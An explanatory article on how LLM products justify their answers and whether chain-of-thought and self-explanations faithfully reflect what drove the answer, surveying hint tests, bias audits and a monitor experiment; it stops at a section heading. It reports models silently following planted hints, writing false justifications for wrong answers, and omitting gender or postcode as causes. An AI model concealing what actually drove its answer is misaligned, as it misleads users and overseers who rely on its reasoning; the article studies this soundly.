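# Justification Displays for Large Language Model Answers and the Limits of Self-Explanation

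## What a justification display shows its reader

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on text that produces its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many products built on LLMs show something beside each answer to account for it, such as a sentence of reasons, a scrolling text of reasoning, a list of web pages, or a highlighted phrase in the user's own document. Any part of an interface that does this is a justification display. Research on these displays belongs to explainable AI, the field that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. The central concern of this research is whether a display shows the basis of the answer, meaning the factors in the input and in the model that caused the model to give this answer rather than another. A display can be sensible, well written and even true without showing that basis.

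### How the text comes about

The way an LLM generates text settles part of the matter in advance. The program takes everything on the page so far, the user's question included, and calculates one further token from it. It adds that token to the end and runs again on the slightly longer text, until the answer is complete. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this as a recursion:

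$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

Here $S_0$ is the user's input, $S_k$ is the text after $k$ rounds, $M$ is the model, and $\oplus$ joins the new token to the end. Nothing carries over from one round to the next except the text itself. (Real systems do store some intermediate results to save time, but the model could recompute all of them from the tokens.)

Their analogy is a person whose memory goes blank every ten seconds, in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. In each interval the person can read the board and add one word. The person would write down intermediate results to find them again, but would also do some sums mentally and write only the outcome, and might use shorthand that a visitor would misread.

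The order in which a model writes its answer and its reasoning determines whether the reasoning can affect the answer. If the reasoning comes first, the model calculates the answer from both the question and the reasoning, so different reasoning can lead to a different answer. If the answer comes first, the model calculates it from the question alone, then generates an explanation from the question and the answer. Deleting that explanation or replacing it with nonsense would not change the answer.

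An explanation written after the answer may still be correct, since the question and the model that produced the answer are both still available, but the order of events doesn't guarantee it. Reasoning written before the answer can influence it, but that doesn't show that any given sentence did, and the text omits any computation the model did without writing it down.

Chain of thought is text that a model writes before its answer and then uses as further input. It began in 2022 as a prompting trick. Users who asked a model to think step by step got better answers to simple logic and maths problems. Since OpenAI released o1 in 2024, developers have trained "reasoning models" to do this without being asked.

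### The kinds of display

Interfaces account for answers in roughly six ways.

| Display | What produces it | When the user gets it | What the user is likely to infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason stated after the answer | The same model, writing on | A moment after the answer | This consideration decided it |
| Chain of thought, streamed live | The same model, on its way to the answer | Before the answer, as the text grows | I am watching the decision happen |
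| Reasoning summary | Usually a second model, which rewrites the chain of thought | Before the answer, in pieces | This is the same reasoning, only shorter |
| Source citations | A search program, the model, or both | With the answer | The answer came from these pages |
| Highlighted inputs | A calculation on the model's internals or on repeated runs | After the answer and some extra computing | These words tipped the result |
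| Follow-up questions | The same model, or a tool that the chat calls | Whenever the user asks | The system remembers why and can tell me |

A stated reason is the easiest justification to build, because any chat service can produce one. *LLMCheckup* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2024) describes a chat tool for questioning an LLM about its own answers, in which the user asks for a rationale and that same LLM writes it.

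A live chain of thought looks like better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, because the user sees it arrive before the answer, but readers can misunderstand how its steps depend on each other. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) gave 80 people with university degrees 50 questions about reasoning texts that two open models had written for easy maths problems. Each question marked one sentence in a text and four earlier ones. Participants had to pick the earlier sentence whose removal had made the model write something different in place of the marked sentence; removing any of the other three had not. They chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

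One of the paper's illustrations shows why. The marked sentence gives the length of a runner's sprint as 60 metres. Most readers would point to the earlier sentence that contains the figure, but the sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." The test is a little harsh, since the model could still find the figure in the maths problem after the researchers had deleted the sentence that repeats it. But a reader can't tell from the text whether a sentence only repeats the problem or affects what the model writes next.

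Most users of the leading commercial models never see a raw chain of thought. OpenAI has withheld it from the public since 2024, as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reported in July 2026, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adopted the same policy. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but the Claude 4 models return a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*.

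Anthropic states in *Thinking*, a guide for software developers, that the visible text is "never the raw chain of thought". A different model writes this text as a summary, and the model that answers never receives it. The summary appears where the chain of thought would, ahead of the answer, but it is not part of the loop described above. The model answers from the original, so the argument that the chain of thought influences the answer does not apply to the summary.

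On Anthropic's newer models, even the summary of the model's reasoning is hidden unless a developer asks for it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* and Google's *Gemini thinking* describe the same default. However, Google directs app developers to two of its testing tools to see what it calls "the full thinking process".

A request for a summary does not always produce one, either. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of European Court of Human Rights cases, OpenAI's service returned an empty summary in 50%, 20% and 7% of cases under three task setups. The model had used an average of 1,700 to 3,500 tokens for reasoning, depending on the setup.

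The companies give several reasons for withholding the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* cites safety. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* is more specific. It concerns models whose parameters anyone can download, so developers can read the raw reasoning. OpenAI still tells those developers not to show it to end users, because it may contain harmful content or reveal the developer's private instructions. It recommends showing a summary instead, and notes that in its own products the model that writes the summary also blocks harmful content.

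Google replaced Gemini's long reasoning text with summaries. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* reports that product manager Logan Kilpatrick called the change "purely cosmetic" and said very few users of the Gemini app read the text anyway.

People easily leave out the word "summary" when they describe a summarized chain of thought. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the company had released the chain of thought behind a celebrated mathematical proof, but the magazine notes that the document was a rewritten summary that two human experts produced with the help of another OpenAI model.

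Citations and highlights come from a different mechanism. The tool that Wang and colleagues built can run a web search on the user's question and offer a link for cross-checking. The search is separate from the answer, so the linked page may support an answer that the model produced without it. Other products search first and put the results in the prompt, where they can influence the output, but a list of links looks the same in both cases.

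Highlighting depends on attribution, a calculated score for how much each part of the input contributed to the answer. Several attribution methods need access to the model's internals, which is one reason *LLMCheckup* works with open models that users can run themselves.

Follow-up questions can be answered by the widest range of mechanisms, but the reader sees the same text box for all of them. The model may write the reply itself, or the chat may translate the question into a command and run a tool. With the largest model that Wang and colleagues tried, this translation was correct for 88% of 119 test questions, so some users will ask for one kind of explanation and get another.

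*RIXA* (Becker, Schwall and colleagues) takes the tool-based approach further. In its demonstration, a user asks about risk factors for heart disease, and the chat calculates which inputs weigh most in a prediction model and draws a chart. The LLM interprets this separate, simpler program for the user, but the arrangement doesn't show how the LLM arrives at its own answers.

A user who types "why did you decide that?" probably also assumes that the system still has its earlier reasoning, which is only sometimes true. Anthropic's newer models keep the reasoning from earlier turns in the input, while its older ones drop it. OpenAI describes a multi-step conversation in which the questions and answers carry over but the reasoning tokens do not. A model without its earlier reasoning composes its explanation from the visible conversation alone, much as a stranger who had read the transcript would.

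### What "real time" demands

In a real-time display, the explanation has to arrive with the answer or within seconds of it, at a cost the operator can afford on every query. Reasoning already adds both delay and expense. OpenAI says a response can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, which it charges for as output whether or not anyone sees them. Developers can lower the reasoning effort to save time and money. They can also ask the model for a short preamble before its deeper reasoning so that the user has something to read sooner, but the model then writes that text before doing most of the work. Anthropic suggests omitting the reasoning summary if the application does not show it, because the answer then starts to appear earlier, though the price stays the same.

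A sentence of reasons uses perhaps thirty more tokens of this budget. Finding out what actually mattered takes far more. In the reading test described above, Levy and colleagues established each dependence by deleting one earlier sentence and having the model rewrite the later one. Mapping every dependence in a text of $n$ sentences this way takes $(n-1)(n-2)/2$ regenerations, or 1,176 for a text of 50 sentences.

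Rerunning the query with one detail of the input changed is more manageable, but it takes at least one full run for each detail, and an application form may have dozens. An operator can do these runs in parallel, so the expense is a bigger obstacle than the delay. Displays written by a model are cheaper than computed ones, which gives operators a financial reason to prefer them.

### Three questions and a refused loan

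People may look at a justification to learn whether there is good reason to believe the answer, where the information came from, or what made the model say it. A display can serve one of these purposes well and be useless for the others.

In an example from OpenAI's documentation, a user asks a model for the capital of France. The answer is six words long, and the reasoning summary is about seventy-five. The summary describes the fact as well known, mentions the option of adding a hint of Parisian charm, and ends with a decision to be direct. It supports the answer only by asserting that the fact is well known, without naming a source. Its account of how the model produced the reply covers only the tone, not what made the model write "Paris".

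In *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, a survey of explainability for LLMs, Herrera (2025) distinguishes between truthful, faithful and plausible explanations. A truthful explanation agrees with the facts or the source material, a faithful one reflects how the model reached its result, and a plausible one convinces its audience. Plausibility doesn't answer any of the three questions, but it strongly influences whether a reader keeps asking them.

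An invented case further clarifies how the questions differ. A bank uses an LLM to decide on loans. An applicant earns 2,400 a month and pays 900 a month on existing debts. The model refuses her, and the reason displayed is that her debts are too high. Someone at the bank then submits a counterfactual input, a copy of the application with one detail changed, in this case the postcode. The model approves the loan. Because LLMs usually pick each token partly at random, the bank runs both versions many times, and the results hold.

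There is arguably good reason to refuse her, since the payments take 37.5% of her income and a cautious lender could defend turning her down on that ground. Both figures are on her form, so a display that highlighted them there would accurately show where the information came from. But the debts were 900 in both the application that the model refused and the one that it approved, so the difference in outcome must come from the postcode. The debts may still have played a part, since with payments of 200 a month the model might have approved her at either address. With the rest of her application unchanged, though, debts of that size were not enough for a refusal without the postcode, which the display leaves out.

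A different display might not have helped. A streamed chain of thought could have shown the 37.5% calculation line by line, a summary could have shortened it, and a link to the bank's lending policy could have supported it. If she had asked whether her postcode mattered, the model would have generated another reply, and a polite "no" would have fitted the conversation.

Herrera uses the refused loan applicant to argue that explanations protect a person's right to challenge an outcome. This applicant was given a legitimate-sounding reason, her debts, and may well spend a year paying them down and apply again from the same address. Nothing she has read would lead her to contest the use of her postcode.

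## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports the actual basis of the answer. It differs from plausibility, which is the degree to which an explanation convinces a reader or resembles one a person would give. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that many researchers conflated the two, and many later papers start from their distinction.

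The refused loan applicant shows how the two can differ. The model approved her application when the bank changed the postcode. Suppose the bank now takes the original form and changes only her monthly debt payments, from 900 to 200. The model still refuses her. On these results, her debts made no difference and the postcode determined the decision.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible** | "We refused you because of your postcode. The same application from another area would have passed." | "Your debts are too high for your income." |
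| **Not plausible** | "Characters 212 to 216 of the input raised the score of the token 'refuse'." | "You applied on a Tuesday." |

Characters 212 to 216 are the postcode, so the sentence about them is as true as the one above it, but almost nobody outside the bank's engineering team would find it convincing. Plausibility depends on the reader. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a diagnosis full of technical terms, which a layperson may accept but a doctor may see through.

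An explanation is dangerous when it is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and mistakes that explanation for the model's real reasoning.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. Over 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74% of the time, and its explanations cited age, skills and character. The researchers then swapped the genders and changed nothing else. If gender had been irrelevant, the model would have kept choosing the 26-year-old. Instead, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. None of its explanations in either version mentioned gender.

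### Correct, consistent and useful explanations

A faithful explanation can accompany a wrong answer. If the model misread the applicant's income as 240 and refused her for that reason, the explanation "your income is only 240" would be faithful even though it misstates her income. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore warn against scoring faithfulness by comparing explanations with correct answers supplied by people, because this rewards the explanation a person would have given. They also advise against asking people to rate faithfulness by reading explanations, because people who need an explanation don't already know how the model reached its answer.

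Self-consistency, meaning that a model's outputs agree with one another, is easier to check than faithfulness. Most tests of faithfulness change the input or the reasoning text, run the model again, and check whether the answers and explanations still fit together. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that a faithful explanation has to pass such tests but that passing them is not enough. A model might use one set of parameters to generate its answer and another to generate its explanation, and the two could agree for unrelated reasons. They think nobody can certify an explanation as faithful without looking inside the model. Even then, they admit, it is unclear how far the two sets of parameters may differ before the explanation stops being faithful.

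A useful explanation is not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg invent a display that colours the input words by their supposed importance. It colours random words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users find coloured words more convincing than coloured punctuation, so they accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The display helps them even though its colours have nothing to do with how the model decides.

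### Completeness and degree

An explanation is complete if it includes every factor that mattered. It can be incomplete without being false. Suppose instead that the model in the loan example approves the applicant once her payments fall to 200, even at her own address. The refusal then depended on both her debts and her postcode, so "Your debts are too high" names a real cause but leaves out another.

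Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers often mistake this kind of omission for unfaithfulness. A model's calculation runs along many paths at once, and any readable account has to compress it. They also found that, for some models, more than half of the reasoning texts that failed a test for mentioning a planted cue passed a different test of faithfulness.

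Brevity is a good reason for some omissions but not others. In the new version of the example, the applicant could get the loan by paying off her debts, so the incomplete reason would be useful to her. But she would never learn that her address also counted against her in the bank's model.

Every readable explanation leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a determined critic can always find an input on which the explanation misrepresents the model. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and call for grading faithfulness by degree instead of labeling explanations faithful or unfaithful.

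Matton and colleagues offer one such scale. They list the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages or genders, and work out two quantities for each concept $C$. The causal effect measures how far the model's answers shift when $C$ changes from its actual value $c$ to each alternative $c'$:

$$\mathrm{CE}(x,C)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}'|}\sum_{c'\in\mathcal{C}'}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(Y\mid x_{c\to c'})\,\|\,P(Y\mid x)\big)$$

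Here $x$ is the question, $Y$ is the answer, $\mathcal{C}'$ is the set of alternative values, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The explanation-implied effect is the rate at which the model's explanations, for the original question and its altered copies, present $C$ as an influence. Faithfulness on that question is the correlation between the two quantities across all concepts. A high score means that the explanations cite influential concepts more often than less influential ones.

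A model's high correlation, however, is weak evidence about the single explanation that a user sees. Suppose the postcode is the only detail that affects a model's answers. If its explanations cited the postcode 30% of the time and every other detail 20% of the time, the correlation would be a perfect 1, but 70% of the explanations would not mention the postcode.

### Does the reasoning have to be sound?

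*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sets out three requirements that a chain of thought must all meet to be faithful. The reasoning must be procedurally sound, meaning that it follows the proper standards for its kind, such as logic or the law. Its statements must be causally relevant, so a statement fails if replacing it with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged. The reasoning must also be complete, although it does not need a line of text for every internal operation.

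One illustration is a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm, given in a prompt with a false hint that the three lengths add up to 32. A model may work through the geometry correctly, then copy 32 into its last step without mentioning the hint. In that case, the visible steps don't account for the answer.

The replacement test suits text that comes before the answer. For a reason written afterwards, the test has to change the thing the reason names instead of the reason itself. The bank, for example, should alter the debts on the form.

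Soundness can conflict with the other requirements. Suppose the model multiplies the applicant's monthly payments by twelve to get 10,800, compares this annual total with her monthly income of 2,400, and refuses her because her debts exceed her income. A chain of thought that sets this out is unsound. If the model did refuse her for that reason, the text is still an accurate report, and it is useful because anyone at the bank could spot the mistake. Rewriting it with the correct ratio of payments to income, 37.5%, would make the reasoning sound, but the text would no longer report why the model refused her.

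The 2025 paper partly concedes the point by granting that a flawed chain of thought may reflect the model's real strategy. When Barez and colleagues revised the paper in 2026, they wrote that soundness is "not a strict requirement" because the model can reason incorrectly. They also made causal dependence a separate requirement, meaning that the conclusion must depend on the stated reasoning. They still call all four requirements jointly necessary, which is hard to reconcile with their concession about soundness.

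Their summary definition, which does not mention soundness, is better than the list. Under that definition, an explanation is faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate. The original aim was to say when people may trust a chain of thought, which does require good reasoning as well as honest reporting. But soundness is a test of the decision, and if explanations had to pass it to count as faithful, a faithful explanation could never expose a bad decision.

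People also rationalise, so even the reduced standard may seem harsh. Barez and colleagues defend it on three grounds. First, others can check a professional's account against documents and licences, while users often accept a chain of thought without checking it. Second, training can teach a model, deliberately or by accident, to omit its objectives from the text, which is not how people normally learn to speak. Third, researchers may inspect a model's internals in ways that would be illegal and immoral with a person's mind.

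### What the tests take for granted

Nobody can observe the basis of an answer directly, so a test of faithfulness has to assume something about how reasoning shows up in behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg reviewed the existing tests and identified three such assumptions, without endorsing them. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that none of the three holds for LLMs.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A tester who accepts it can reject any explanation method that gives different explanations for two models that always make the same decisions. The assumption is doubtful for any system, since two clerks can reach the same total by different methods. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that even a single LLM can give different answers, and different explanations, when the same prompt is run again.

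Matton and colleagues address much of this objection by sampling many responses to each version of a question and comparing how often each answer appears. The result is harder to put into a sentence, though. If a certain postcode raises the refusal rate from 40% to 70%, the postcode clearly affects the model's decisions, but many of the people refused would have been refused anyway.

Under the prediction assumption, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Two nearly identical applications with the same outcome should therefore come with nearly identical explanations. But inputs that look identical to a person can affect an LLM very differently. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite evidence that spacing, capital letters and punctuation can alter the output, and that asking for an explanation can make a model less accurate.

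If everything that changes an answer is part of its basis, then even a comma can count, although citing one in a letter to a customer would be absurd. To avoid mistaking this sort of noise for a reason, the bank could reword the application without changing its meaning, and count the postcode as an influence only if changing it affects the decisions more than the rewording does.

The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently of the rest. Explanations that highlight parts of the input rely on this assumption. So does the usual test of them, in which a tester deletes the highlighted words and expects the answer to change. The loan decision that needed both causes violates the assumption, because the applicant's debts count only in combination with her postcode.

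Another failure, which Herrewijnen and colleagues point out, is that an LLM can use what it learned in training to answer even when the relevant input is missing. Models have continued to classify texts as positive or negative after researchers removed every word that expressed a feeling. Edited text can also look so odd that the model refuses to answer, in which case the tester learns nothing about the deleted words.

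This objection is less damaging than the other two, as the paper partly recognises. If an explanation attributes an answer to certain words and removing them does not change the answer, that can itself be evidence that the explanation was unfaithful. The inference fails when something else in the input was enough to produce the same answer.

### When either cause would have been enough

A third version of the loan example has this structure. The table shows all three versions.

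| What the bank submits | The postcode alone decides | The refusal needs both | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments of 900, her postcode | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Payments of 900, another postcode | Approved | Approved | Refused |
| Payments of 200, her postcode | Refused | Approved | Refused |
| Payments of 200, another postcode | Approved | Approved | Approved |

In the last column, changing one detail at a time never changes the outcome. The everyday test for a cause is whether the result would have happened without it, and by that test neither the debts nor the postcode caused the refusal. Philosophers call this overdetermination. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) describes the usual remedy, which is to ask whether the result would depend on a factor if some of the others were different. Both factors count as causes here, because the outcome would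 depend on the postcode if the payments were 200, and on the debts if the postcode were different.

Some working definitions of faithfulness don't account for this. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful if it mentions an added detail when, and only when, that detail changes the decision. If this rule were applied to the last column one detail at a time, an explanation that mentioned neither the debts nor the postcode would count as faithful.

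*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) offers a better model. It concerns autonomous systems that crash in a scene with several obstacles. A sufficient explanation there is a minimal set of obstacles that still causes the crash when all the others are gone, and a single crash can have more than one such set. By analogy, a faithful explanation of the overdetermined refusal would name the debts and the postcode and add that either was enough. (A display that gives each input a score faces the further problem of how to divide the credit.)

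Redundancy also occurs inside models. To find the square root of 144, an LLM might recall the fact, calculate the answer and match the problem to similar ones, all at once. Barez and colleagues describe a test in which the answer stayed at 12 after researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from the chain of thought. They conclude that the step had little causal effect. But a backup route could produce the same result, so the model may still have used the step when it was there.

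### Reasons and calculations

The explanation "We refused you because of your postcode" gives a reason but doesn't describe the calculation that led from the postcode to the refusal. It can still be faithful, depending on how much detail one demands.

Matton and colleagues work with concepts such as age and gender because models' explanations usually refer to concepts of this kind. Barez and colleagues, in their revised paper, require a correct causal abstraction, a simplified causal account that correctly describes the important parts of the computation and may omit the rest. A bare statement of the reason can meet that standard, but it would not satisfy Parcalabescu and Frank, who want to see how the explanation corresponds to what happens inside the model.

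The applicant needs to know which facts about her affected the decision, so that she can correct them, change them or object to their use. She does not need the internal calculation, and a list of token scores would not help her. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that the most faithful explanations are often the hardest for non-experts to understand.

An auditor needs the same kind of reasons, but across many decisions, because one refusal can't show whether the postcode regularly matters or whether the displayed reasons regularly omit it. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes such an audit, in which LLMs act as loan officers on 2,500 synthetic applications. The method reports a detail as an unmentioned bias only if it has a statistically significant effect on the decisions and the models' reasoning rarely cites it when the decision changed.

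Input tests may not be enough for a researcher who wants to predict or repair a model. Two models could respond identically to every postcode the bank has tried, one because it associates them with low house prices and the other because it associates them with an ethnic group. They might still respond differently to a new postcode. Telling them apart in advance requires some knowledge of the internal calculation. Descriptions of that calculation need testing too. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) proposes crediting a plain-language description of what a model is doing in proportion to the number of correct predictions it yields about the model's behaviour under changed conditions.

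An explanation's wording determines whether it can be wrong only about the reasons for an answer or also about the steps that produced it. "Your debts counted against you" gives only a reason. "I divided 900 by 2,400, got 37.5% and compared it with our limit of 35%" also describes steps, and that description may be false even if the debts did count. A chain of thought usually describes steps, although many of its readers need only the reasons.

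### Explanations people can act on

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt the existing tests, so they propose that researchers also judge self-explanations by their actionability, meaning how well they help people make better-informed decisions and take effective action. For example, a model could translate the output of a technical explanation method for someone not trained to read it. It could set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor. Several models could argue different sides of a question before a group decides. They suggest experiments to test whether people given such explanations decide better than people without them, but their paper is an opinion piece and reports no results.

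The proposal works best when the reader treats the text as an argument. A loan officer who has not yet decided can check the 37.5% figure and consider whether it is too high. Faithfulness hardly matters to her, because the figure is correct regardless of why the model produced it.

The applicant is in a different position because her next step depends on how the model will treat her next application. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept this limit: "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". They present actionability as a complement to faithfulness and explicitly reject it as a substitute. This partly conflicts with their claim that self-explanations can be "questionably faithful, and yet highly actionable", which seems true for the officer but false for the applicant.

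Suppose the applicant acts on the sentence about her debts by reducing her payments to 200. If the refusal needed both causes, she gets the loan. If the postcode alone decided it, or if either cause was enough, the model refuses her again, even though the sentence she read is the same in all three cases.

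## Reasoning text shown before the answer

A chain of thought comes before the answer and can affect it, but a reader cannot check whether the text includes everything that influenced the answer. Researchers can check for an omission when they already know one influence, which is easiest when they add it themselves. In a hint test, they put a cue in the prompt and see whether a model that follows the cue also mentions it.

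### How a hint test works

Suppose a researcher gives a model 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each and records its answers. She then asks each question again with an added line suggesting an option the model did not choose, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C." The model switches to the suggested option on 40 questions. Of the 40 chains of thought for those switched answers, 10 mention the professor, so the disclosure rate is 25%.

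The other 60 questions are excluded from the disclosure rate because the hint did not produce the hinted answer, so there was nothing to disclose. The rate would be undefined for a model that ignored every hint.

Some of the 40 switches may be due to random sampling. The researcher can estimate how many by counting switches to options that no hint recommended. If 8 answers switched to the two remaining options combined, that is roughly 4 per option by chance, so about 4 of the 40 switches probably had nothing to do with the hint. That leaves 36, and if all 10 mentions of the hint are among them, the corrected rate is 28%. Anthropic's 2025 study, described below, makes a similar correction.

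### What models leave out

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, described in TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale*, they showed GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The examples contained nothing false, but their arrangement made the models more likely to choose A on later questions. TecnoAndroid illustrates the effect with a quiz on the capital of Australia that lists Sydney first. A model might choose Sydney and justify the choice by citing the city's fame, without mentioning the pattern.

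Those models had no special training in reasoning. In April 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models with such training, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarizes the study as finding that the texts that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space was evidently not the reason for the omissions.

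In another experiment, the Anthropic researchers trained models with rewards for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to use the hints, but their chains of thought mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that the chains of thought often gave false arguments for the wrong option instead. This is worse than an omission, because a reader who checks the argument is checking something that played no part in the choice.

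These rates are low, but older models did worse. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that reasoning models mention cues significantly more often than models without reasoning training, even after accounting for false positives.

Young repeated the Anthropic test on 12 open models with 498 questions and the same six categories of hint. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size hardly predicted its rate. DeepSeek R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of disclosure.

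Young's figures show that this definition matters a great deal. He scored every switched answer in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the chain of thought depended on the hint. In the second, any match in a search for telltale words counted as disclosure, and texts with no match went to a panel of three other models.

| Hint | What the prompt contains | Disclosure, judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosure, by word search and panel |
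|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | A claim that the model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | The opinion of a Stanford professor | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | A tag that appears to hold the answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | A note on the answer that the marking software expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unethical information | An answer from unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

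(The sixth hint moved the target option to position A. It changed few answers, and it left no words for a search to find.)

The two standards differ most on the professor's opinion. Nearly every text disclosed it by the looser standard, but only about half did by the stricter one. Chains of thought that run "The professor says C, but let me work it out myself" and then arrive at C would explain the difference, because they mention the cue but present the answer as independent of it.

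Models mentioned the hints that look like cheating most often and the social ones least often. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If models tend to comment on what looks suspicious, a test that plants suspicious cues will overstate how often they mention ordinary ones, such as a postcode on a loan form.

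### Cues that arrive through tools

A multiple-choice exam with a planted answer is very different from how people use LLMs at work, where much of the input comes from emails, databases and search results. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) reports a test closer to that setting. The test covered 15 open models, including several released in 2026, such as DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2, Kimi K2.6 and Gemma 4.

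The researchers wrote 100 scenarios, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and added material that revealed which side the user would favour. This was either a plain summary of the user's views or something from which the model would have to infer them, such as emails or browsing history. The same material appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. A chain of thought passed only if it stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user's preference, not if it merely mentioned the preference.

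On all 15 models, this decision appeared in the reasoning text more often for summaries than for raw material, and more often for the user's message than for a tool result. The gap between the user's message and a tool result ranged from 8 percentage points on GLM 5.2 to 77 on one of the OLMo models.

Because a model can only conceal an influence it has followed, Gema and colleagues also calculate the share of all answers that follow the preference silently:

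$$\text{silent adoption} = \text{rate of following the cue} \times (1 - \text{rate of stating the decision})$$

Silent adoption is the share of all answers that follow the cue without an accompanying statement. If half the answers follow the cue and 40% of those come with a statement, silent adoption is 30%. On every model, silent adoption was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool results than for user messages.

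These levels call for some caution because each scenario came with cues for both sides, so a model that ignored the cues and always leaned one way could match them about half the time. Matching rates, pooled across models, ranged from 43% to 58%. The researchers reduced the problem by counting only scenarios on which the same model took no firm position without a cue. Still, some of the "silent" matches may be coincidences, and if cues in tool results have less effect than cues in messages, coincidence could also explain part of the gap between the two.

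A further experiment does not depend on what counts as a statement. GPT-5.6-Luna, acting as a monitor, scored how strongly the answer in each transcript catered to the user. When it could see the context, reasoning and answer, it ranked a tailored transcript above an untailored one 71% to 73% of the time (chance is 50%). Removing the chain of thought lowered this by only one or two points when the cue was in the user's message, and by no detectable amount when the cue came through a tool. The reasoning text therefore added very little to what this monitor could get from the rest of the transcript, though it helped a weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, slightly more.

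A bank's LLM would normally fetch an applicant's details, including her postcode, from a database. If the results carry over, its chain of thought would disclose less about its use of the postcode than if the model had received the postcode another way.

### Telling the model to report hints

An operator might instruct the model to report whatever influenced it. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tried this with 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. Under an ordinary prompt, 20.7% of responses mentioned the planted hint. This figure includes trials where the model ignored the hint, so it is not comparable with Anthropic's 25%. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning did not significantly change the rate. Instructing them to look for hints and state what they found raised it to 100%.

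Mehta added the instruction to 220 questions that contained no hint, and 68.2% of the responses still counted as reporting one. In a separate comparison, the instruction cut accuracy from 43.6% to 27.7% and raised the share of answers that followed the misleading hint from 29.5% to 53.2%. Mehta suggests that writing about a hint makes it more prominent to the model.

The false-report figure is probably too high, though. Mehta detected reports by searching for terms such as "hint", "tag" and "I notice". As he describes the method, a response stating that the question contains no hints would also match, and the instruction invites such statements. He did not check the search results against human readings.

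Mehta also asked each model afterwards whether it had noticed a hint, and under the ordinary prompt the models said yes in 99.4% of replies. He concludes that they had seen the hints and deliberately did not mention them. But his question was leading and the hint was still visible when he asked it, so a model could have first noticed the hint then. His counts are also hard to reconcile, because he lists 317 cases in which a model followed a hint and denied noticing it, while his confirmation rates allow only about 33 denials in total.

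Gema and colleagues tried a milder instruction to attribute relevant information to its source and explain how it shaped the answer. The instruction narrowed the gap in silent adoption between tool results and user messages on seven of the 15 models and widened it on four. On four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because silent adoption rose for user messages, but an operator who tracked only the gap would have recorded an improvement.

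### Altering the text

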